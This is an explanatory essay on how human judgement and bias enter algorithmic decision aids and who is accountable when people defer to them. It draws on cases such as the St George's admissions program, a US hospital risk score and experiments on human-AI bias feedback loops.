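# How human biases enter algorithmic decision systems, and who answers when people rely on machine recommendations

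## Decision aids, human bias and accountability: the basic ideas

A decision aid is software that gives a score, ranking, classification or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Job centres, police forces, hospitals, lenders and armed forces use such software. Some decision aids learn patterns from past records, and others apply rules that officials wrote in advance. Lawmakers and managers often count on the person using the software to catch its mistakes. Whether people do catch them depends on psychology, workload, screen design, office politics and whether anyone has to answer for a mistake that gets through.

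Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's public employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. Client advisers supervised the system and had the authority to change its classifications. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

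An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The Polish advisers had the formal power to override but often could not use it in practice. This is called nominal oversight, in which reviewers lack the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes. Its opposite in law is meaningful human review, by someone able and authorised to reach a different decision on the evidence. Legislators and courts have had trouble distinguishing the two.

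### From the designer to the affected person

A caseworker in a benefits office might open a file and see a fraud risk of 8 out of 10 above the first page. By then, several people will have made decisions that affect the file, most of them without knowing it existed.

The developer, the party that built the system, had to choose the outcome the model would predict, which is called the label. For benefit fraud, the label records whom investigators looked into and found against, because no office has a list of everyone who has committed fraud. The label therefore reflects earlier human decisions. Developers often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about, as when a hospital uses the cost of past care in place of illness. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written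 for the US standards agency NIST, places such choices in a "pre-design" stage, along with the decision to use AI at all. Who holds power at that stage matters a good deal, since a narrow view of the problem affects everything built on it.

The training data come next. These are the past cases from which the model learns. The model turns each new file into a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which a score counts as high. Somebody else designs the screen, deciding whether it shows a number or a red flag and whether it gives reasons or any sign of uncertainty. The deployer, the party that uses the system to make decisions about people, sets the reviewer's daily quota. The claimant is at the end of the chain and may not know that a score exists. The chain can also loop back. If investigators visit only claimants with high scores, they will find fraud only in that group, and those findings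 become the training data for the next model.

Rule-based systems have no training data, but they still reflect their designers' judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. The scheme relied on the contested judgement that such a discrepancy is good evidence of a debt.

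The system has therefore already settled which data count and what to infer from them before the caseworker sees a recommendation. The EDPS argues that if the reviewer then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the grade. This is only weak evidence that they deferred to the tool, because they would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right. Distinguishing deference from sensible agreement requires looking at the cases in which the tool was wrong.

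### Cognitive bias, statistical bias and prejudice

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things in these debates, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable error in human judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972. The standard example is anchoring, in which people who see a number first tend to stay too close to it when they make their own estimate. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. These errors come from mental shortcuts that usually serve people well, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed biases are reasonable rules of thumb for the problems people actually face. Schwartz and colleagues grant that the shortcuts can help, but warn that the biases are mostly unconscious, so people do not gain control over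 them by being told about them. This is a problem for organisations that rely mainly on training to prevent bias.

Statistical bias is a property of estimates. It is the average estimate minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Random error pushes some estimates up and others down, so it averages out over many cases, but bias does not. Suppose a model overestimates the reoffending risk of people under 25 by five percentage points on average. Its bias for that group is +5 points. If it underestimates the risk of an equally large group of older people by five points, its bias over everyone is zero, and an auditor who checks only the overall figure will miss both errors. An unrepresentative sample can cause such bias without anyone intending harm.

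Prejudice is an unfavourable attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. A single official can act on it, but an institution can also disadvantage a group when unprejudiced staff follow existing rules, which Schwartz and colleagues call systemic bias. American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Under federal guidelines on hiring, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact, whatever the employer intended.

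The three overlap most where human decisions become training data. If prejudiced managers turned down good applicants for years, a model can predict those managers' decisions with no statistical bias and still be badly wrong about who would have done the job well. They also overlap when people use a model's output, through selective adherence, the tendency to follow machine advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. A caseworker who distrusts immigrants may accept high fraud scores for immigrants but question the same scores for others. Confirmation bias and prejudice then both affect the caseworker's decisions, even though the scores themselves may be sound.

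### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis automated tracking system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because their captains thought the cruiser's more sophisticated system gave its crew information they lacked. Although the captains deferred to a crew with a better machine rather than to a machine alone, they still gave up a correct identification.

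Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram might overlook a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it. The same radiologist might order a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it as suspicious, even though earlier images show the same harmless shadow. The distinction comes from studies of pilots in flight simulators.

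Commission errors are easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes up a proposal to count the cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement after a wrong suggestion from the system. This method separates automation bias from other lapses, but it requires a first judgement recorded before the system gives its answer. The caseworker who sees "8 out of 10" before opening the file never forms one, so no log can show what the caseworker would have decided alone, and anchoring and automation bias are practically impossible to tell apart.

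People's tendency to defer to machine recommendations varies with the setting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Deployers control how much effort a correction takes. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification, people will be more likely to agree.

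People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too much on security-scanning software, draws on research on people that distinguishes misuse, or over-reliance, from disuse, which false alarms often cause. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, was so used to cryptic and mostly harmless error messages that she ignored them, and she did not notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both problems automation bias. Most researchers use the term only for over-reliance, and this narrower sense is more useful because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A warning that makes one reviewer more careful, for example, may teach another to ignore warnings.

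### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

"A human in the loop" can describe different jobs. The AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the term in the strict sense, for a person who approves each decision before anyone acts on it. A human on the loop watches the system in real time and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command has the broader task of shaping how an organisation uses the system and evaluating it over time. Much of that evaluation involves checking totals afterwards, such as how many people the system refused, how often staff overrode it, and which groups did worse.

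Each position has its own weakness. The person who approves every case gets tired and falls behind. The person who monitors has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens and then take over within seconds. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. The person who reviews totals finds problems only after the harm is done, which is why the EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind. Yet only this reviewer can see a pattern, for example that the system flags single mothers twice as often as anyone else. A caseworker with one wrongly flagged file can't tell whether it is part of a pattern, because that shows only when many files are compared.

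The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) combines these arrangements. It asks for a maximum workload per shift, authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a log of every override. Auditors would then sample a suggested 10% of the decision logs. The checklist also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention is not ready for use.

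Effective oversight also takes more than tools and time. The EDPS adopts four conditions for it from Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks. It presents Robodebt as a failure of the last condition, because many employees processed debt notices without proper review. But it also blames internal policies and performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Because management imposed those targets, "intentions" seems a poor word for what went wrong.

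### Causing, being to blame, being liable and being accountable

When something goes wrong, asking who is responsible means asking several questions at once. Suppose a Polish adviser left a jobseeker in a category with little support, and the jobseeker lost a training place she needed and should have had.

Many people helped cause this outcome: the adviser let the classification stand, the manager discouraged overrides, and the designers decided how much age and work history should count. Causation alone does not make any of them blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. An adviser who could not see how the category came about, and whose manager had banned overrides, would have had little of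 that knowledge or freedom, and so would have a much better excuse than the manager.

Legal liability concerns whom the law can punish or compel to pay. It usually requires fault, but under strict liability a manufacturer may owe compensation without being at fault. With software, the person at fault is typically the programmer or designer, while the person whose act directly causes the harm is typically the user. This observation by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, reported in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, explains much of the difficulty with software. The chain is longer still with general-purpose AI, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules suit harms that are hard to trace to any one design choice.

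Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Publishing information, such as a ministry's whole scoring formula, does not by itself meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it.

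An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody is effectively made to explain it, answer for it or repair it. In 2004, Andreas Matthias made the stronger, more philosophical claim that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for some machine-caused harms. An accountability gap can exist without a responsibility gap, as when everyone knows which official approved a bad system but no forum ever calls that official to account. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The EDPS checklist is meant to prevent this by requesting a root-cause analysis after each failure, with "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". That is sensible, though an internal review with no outside forum would not count as accountability in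 Bovens's sense.

### Four questions for any case

Bail hearings, insurance claims and air strikes have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable:

1. **Whose judgement entered the system, and where?** It may have come in through the label, a proxy, a written rule or a cut-off. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, it relied on schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The judgement that a school's history should count against a pupil's promise came from people.
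2. **What did the reviewer see, and how long did they have?** Job descriptions are a poor guide here. Screens, quotas and override logs are better.
3. **What happened when the machine was wrong?** Average accuracy does not answer this. A reviewer who agrees with a system that is right 95% of the time will look excellent, and may have caught none of the other 5%.
4. **Who answered for it?** This means a named person or organisation, a forum that could question them, and some consequence they stood to face. An apology to no one in particular does not qualify, and neither does the dismissal of the last employee to touch the file if nobody questions those who chose the system.

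## A medical school's admissions program and a hospital risk score: how designers' judgements enter

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its 2,500 yearly applicants on their written applications alone. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, thought a computer could do this work faster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. He also hoped the program would be more consistent, since it would apply the same rules to every applicant.

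Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, according to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as a rate of agreement, from a 1979 trial in which the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

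The label was the panel's past decisions, which had penalised some applicants. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average.

Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. The same applicant entered as a non-white woman scored 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans said that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the 15 and 3 points, although IEEE Spectrum describes those points as subtracted from the score, and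 Collier's account implies that the program added them.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson report its estimate that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports the figure more narrowly, as up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in one year.

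The agreement rate in the 1979 trial could not have shown whether the program discriminated. A program that copied a prejudiced panel perfectly would have scored 100%. And 60 applicants in 2,000 is 3%, less than the 5–10% on which the program and the panel already disagreed.

The program's bias was not obvious from the school's student body either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge attributes part of this to clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places after exam results. Clearing accounted for 37% of the non-Caucasian students and 11% of the Caucasian students. Applicants whom the program had marked down could still get in later on their grades. Their success is some evidence that marking them down was a mistake even by the school's own academic standards.

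Accounts differ on who knew that the program used race. The school said it did not know, and that no review had raised the point. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff who reviewed the program noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, and that Franglen assured them the effect would be marginal. Collier, who is not a neutral witness but quotes an internal memo, says that Evans raised the discrimination in 1984 and that his line manager told him to keep it confidential.

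A minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had changed its procedures (*st georges medical school*, Hansard, 1988). The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school, which offered places to three people it had previously rejected. A forum had therefore asked questions and passed judgement, but the consequences were slight.

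Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. That is mostly right, but automation changed two things. Many staff came to regard the program as beyond question and stopped asking how it told applicants apart. It also made the discrimination provable, because Collier could run the same applicant through it twice, changing only sex and race. Nobody could run that test on a panel of doctors, and the other London schools, some with fewer minority students, had no program to inspect.

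### Why deleting the group does not delete the penalty

Franglen's program had race as an explicit input. Removing it may not be enough to fix the program, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, with the same spread of exam marks. Selectors rate everyone by exam mark but take 10 points off anyone in group B:

selectors' rating = mark − 10 × B

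Here B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. A model with both inputs will recover this rule exactly.

Now delete B and fit the model again, leaving in a harmless-looking feature, D, for whether the applicant grew up in a certain district. Say that 80% of group B did and 20% of group A did, and that the district has nothing to do with exam marks. Group B then makes up 80% of applicants from the district, whose average penalty in the selectors' ratings was 8 points. It makes up 20% of applicants from elsewhere, whose average penalty was 2. The best-fitting model is therefore:

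model's rating = mark − 2 − 6 × D

Members of group B now lose 6.8 points on average and members of group A lose 3.2, so a gap of 3.6 points has returned between two equally able groups, although the model has no record of who belongs to which. The burden has also shifted within the groups, and someone in group A who grew up in the district now loses 8 points because of a prejudice that was never aimed at them.

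More features bring back more of the penalty. If a second feature splits the groups in the same way, and is unrelated to the first within each group, the gap grows to 5.3 points. In this set-up the general rule is

returning gap = original penalty × R²

where R² measures how well the remaining features, taken together, predict group membership. With enough of them it approaches 1, and the full 10 points return.

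Real features can predict group membership very well. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes how auditors who lack data on race infer it from people's names and home addresses to test insurers' models for discrimination. According to the paper, this imperfect inference can distort the audit. But a model has the same kind of clues, and often many more. Amazon abandoned a tool for ranking software developers after it marked down graduates of all-women colleges and any résumé containing the word "women". Language models can also absorb human bias from the human-written text they learn from.

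The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the university application form, because without it no one could compare the racial makeup of applicants and entrants. Leaving race off the form to protect minorities would also prevent this comparison.

### A hospital score that predicted spending

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

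In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score. They had its inputs, its outputs and the patients' later medical records, a rare combination for a commercial product. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who received background information and considered whether to enrol them.

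The score did not use race. It took a year of insurance claims and predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and health systems treated the result as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients of different races with the same score were equally ill. Writing H for health and R for the score, an unbiased score in this sense would satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

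Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

When compared by cost instead of health, Black and White patients were nearly equal. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the tool's predictions against cost, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have passed it.

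The two results fit together because $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but transport, work or childcare may still make it harder for poorer ones to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also list distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible causes. Whatever the causes, predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the gap in spending was real.

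They then trained three new models on the same patients, again without using race as an input, varying only the label. The table covers the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
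| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, but the new group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending. That drawback matters much less if the aim is to help the sickest patients than if it is to save money.

The abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a separate simulation. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The rise measures how far the original score was from treating equally ill patients equally. None of the retrained models came near 46.5%.

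Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the score's bias, but doctors may have corrected none of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. The reported P value for this difference is 0.83. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on matters outside the doctors' control, such as where the practice was, so it is a rough measure of their judgement.

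The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In voluntary, unpaid work with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The study did not name the company. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Nobody had to explain the choice of label to a body that could impose consequences.

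### Copied decisions and a wrong target

Both tools did what their designers had asked. Franglen's program at St George's matched the panel's choices, but those choices were themselves discriminatory. The hospital score predicted a year's medical costs, which result from many choices by patients, doctors and insurers rather than a single set of biased decisions. Prejudice may well have contributed to those costs, but the score would have underestimated Black patients' needs even if every doctor had been fair and only transport and working hours had kept people from getting care.

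The remedies also differ. The hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results, so the researchers could replace one label with another from the same data. St George's had no such alternative, because a medical school can see how its own students turn out but never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, except for the few who get in by another route. St George's could have removed the explicit penalty for names and sex, but a program fitted to the panel's ratings might have reproduced it through other information about applicants.

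The two cases would also differ under American discrimination law. The St George's penalty would count as disparate treatment, while the race-blind hospital score would be, at most, disparate impact.

### Other places where judgement enters

Critics often attribute choices like these to designers' cognitive biases. This is hard to prove because deadlines, budgets and the available data would often lead an unbiased designer to the same choice. Notes from the time could help settle the question, as could an experiment that changed the designers' incentives but kept the task the same.

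Convenience and incentive explain well enough why the risk score's designers chose cost as the label. Costs were already in the claims data, much of the industry used them, and one purpose of the programmes was to save money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) attributes label bias to "practical compromises", and *Introducing the Team Card* traces this case to whether the designers meant to cut costs or widen access to care. The choice can be explained without the alleged bias, attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face and fail to notice the switch. At St George's, the evidence points to a different cause, prejudice.

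The usual explanation for bias in sampling is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where looking is easiest. Health records cover only people who use health care. To simulate who appears in them, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) draws on factors from earlier research that include income, health insurance, stable housing and confidence in dealing with medical matters. These factors all affect who is in the records before a developer opens them. A developer may be wrong to treat those patients as typical, but the low cost of existing records is enough to explain their use.

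**Features**, the inputs a model uses, have drawn allegations of stereotyping and confirmation bias. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that a common formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment implying that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. The adjustment could have kept some Black patients from getting a transplant. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* describes the same dispute in Britain. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk model that used nationality as an input.

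However, there is a serious case for keeping race in medical predictions. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out the argument of the economist Charles Manski and colleagues that a predictor needs only a statistical association with the outcome, whatever the reason for it. Leaving out such a predictor makes predictions less accurate, so patients may get worse treatment.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that such reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy. Two people may have identical arrest records, though one lives in a more heavily policed area. Fewer offences are needed to build up that record where there are more police, so if the area itself has little effect on crime, the person living there has probably offended less but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the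 neighbourhood to raise that person's score, which is correct for predicting arrests but the wrong direction for predicting crime. More generally, a feature does harm if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated in one direction with the proxy and in the opposite direction with the true outcome.

They tested the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Two models predicted cost. One used all the available data, and the other used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the model that used only current health identified more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. So the disagreement over which features to use is partly about which label to predict. Both sides give reasons for their positions, and I see little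 need for a hidden bias to explain the disagreement.

Designers are alleged to anchor on a familiar number when they set thresholds. Limited capacity is a simpler explanation than anchoring for a cut-off at the 97th percentile, since a programme with few places needs a high cut-off whoever sets it.

**Error costs** are the weights that designers give to different mistakes. These weights are alleged to reflect availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to what comes easily to mind. Medical school staff remember students who failed more easily than rejected applicants who would have become good doctors, because they never meet those doctors. But staff also have to teach the failing students and lose nothing by rejecting a good applicant. Self-interest would therefore produce the same caution, and the St George's record does not distinguish between the two explanations.

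The decision about when to stop testing is the best candidate for a real cognitive bias. Franglen adjusted his program until it agreed with the panel, and the school took the agreement as proof that the program worked. This looks like confirmation bias, since nobody seems to have looked as hard for cases in which the panel was wrong. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the school also wanted to save its assessors' time. In the hospital case, stopping early was normal professional practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost as a measure would have passed a conventional validity check.

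### The search for a better label

Later research supports the view that the cost label biased the hospital's risk score. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance play a central role in racial gaps in health spending. Developers may be able to spot a biased label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that identified the least biased of the hospital study's three labels using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

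The replacement label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a patient sees a clinician who looks for it and writes it down. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care. If underdiagnosis affected Black patients at the hospital, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real gap, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still rank some of these patients too low.

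Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much such records miss. They studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline one. But even after two abnormal results in primary care at least 90 days apart, only 24% of people with unrecorded anaemia had a diagnosis or treatment on file within a year.

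The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. The models used the same inputs and differed only in their label, which was either the recorded diagnosis or the blood test result. The 10% of people ranked highest included 23–29% fewer with abnormal results when the models were trained on diagnoses than when they were trained on blood tests.

For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the unrecorded cases among them, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. To find them, it selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the diagnosis model, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on the cost of a test and the benefit of an early diagnosis, which the study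 could not estimate.

Doctors did not always leave more cases unrecorded in disadvantaged groups. They recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the most deprived areas, and differences in severity did not explain this. A developer who assumes that medical labels always understate the needs of minorities will sometimes correct them in the wrong direction.

Blood tests are also imperfect labels. The diabetes test may read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, which could explain part of the gain. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin and are less accurate for some racial groups.

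A poor label can also mislead the people who check the model. Jeong and colleagues compared boosting models, a common type of prediction model, trained on four anaemia labels. The model trained on later diagnoses was the best at predicting who would later be diagnosed, but the worst at identifying who had anaemia-range blood at enrolment. A hospital that waited five years and checked its models against its doctors' diagnoses would have picked that model.

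## Experiments in which bias passes from people to a model and back

Human decisions shaped both the St George's model and the hospital score. Psychologists have since tested whether people who work with a biased model become more biased themselves. If their decisions then train the next model, a small error could grow with each round.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports several experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, on whether bias passes from people to a model and back. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, so every set had a known right answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad. People answered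 "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first of four blocks of trials, in which they answered "more sad" 57% of the time.

The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When they trained the same kind of network on the right answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the first network's bias came from the human answers.

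A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad. With the network, they gave an answer on each trial, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the sixth. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they could not have been copying it and must have picked up the bias from earlier trials.

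For comparison, other participants took the network's place and learned from the first group's answers. They called 54.8% of new sets more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Glickman and Sharot showed these participants' answers to another new group, and also ran two versions in which they misled people about whose answers were being shown.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers |
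|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | Rose to 61% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | Rose to 55% |
| People | Network | 32% | Rose to 55% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant rise |

People deferred to the same human answers nearly three times as often when they believed a machine had produced them. The network's larger bias also had an effect, and the rise was greatest when people saw the network's answers and knew their source.

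The experiment ended after one pass from people to a network and then to a new group of people. Nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers, so the claim that errors compound over many rounds is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### Why a classifier can amplify a small lean

A classifier that has to answer "sad" or "happy" does best by giving whichever answer is more likely for the set in front of it:

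answer "sad" if P(people say "sad" | this set) > 0.5

Suppose there are 100 sets of faces. For 40 clearly happy sets, people say "sad" 20% of the time. For 40 clearly sad sets, they say it 80% of the time. The other 20 are borderline, half of them truly sad, and people say "sad" 65% of the time. Overall, people say "sad" for 8 + 32 + 13 = 53 sets.

The classifier answers "happy" for the first 40 sets and "sad" for the other 60. This increases the bias toward "sad" from 3 points to 10, because the classifier always answers "sad" on the borderline sets, where people do so 65% of the time. Its training rewarded this behavior, which matches people's answers 77% of the time. A program that answered at random in the same proportions as people would match them only about 65% of the time.

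A model amplifies people's bias more when their answers are noisy. If the answers were pure guesswork with a 3-point lean towards "sad", every set of faces would have a 53% chance of that label, and the best strategy for predicting the labels would be to answer "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random labels with that lean, and it did this. When they instead switched 3% of the correct labels to produce the same lean, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' real answers, which were 63% accurate, fell between these extremes, and the network trained on them had a bias of 15 points.

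Much of the amplification therefore comes from forcing the model to give a yes-or-no answer. In the example above, a well-calibrated model that reported probabilities would still average 53%. A deployer who turns those probabilities into a red flag reintroduces the amplification.

### Moving dots and pictures of managers

Glickman and Sharot also asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. A program that overstated the figure by 25 points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points. The shift was about 5 points in a follow-up where people worked with only that program, and for longer. People thus absorbed roughly a tenth to a fifth of the program's error. A program that was always right made people more accurate, by about as much as the biased one made them more biased. But people thought the accurate program had influenced them more, which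 suggests that their accounts of their own bias would be unreliable.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people: a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

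This is weaker evidence than the face experiment because the question has no definite right answer, and participants may have guessed what the researchers expected after seeing a series of pictures labelled as financial managers. A comparison group that saw a balanced set of managers would have been more informative than one that saw patterns.

### Errors that remain when the aid is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens when people stop using a biased aid. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong when the cells were 40% dark and 60% light.

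In the second of their three experiments, people with the aid got 35% of these images wrong, compared with 6% for people without it. After the researchers removed the aid, the first group still got 18% wrong, and the second 5%. In the third experiment, the errors fell only slightly, from 37% to 33%.

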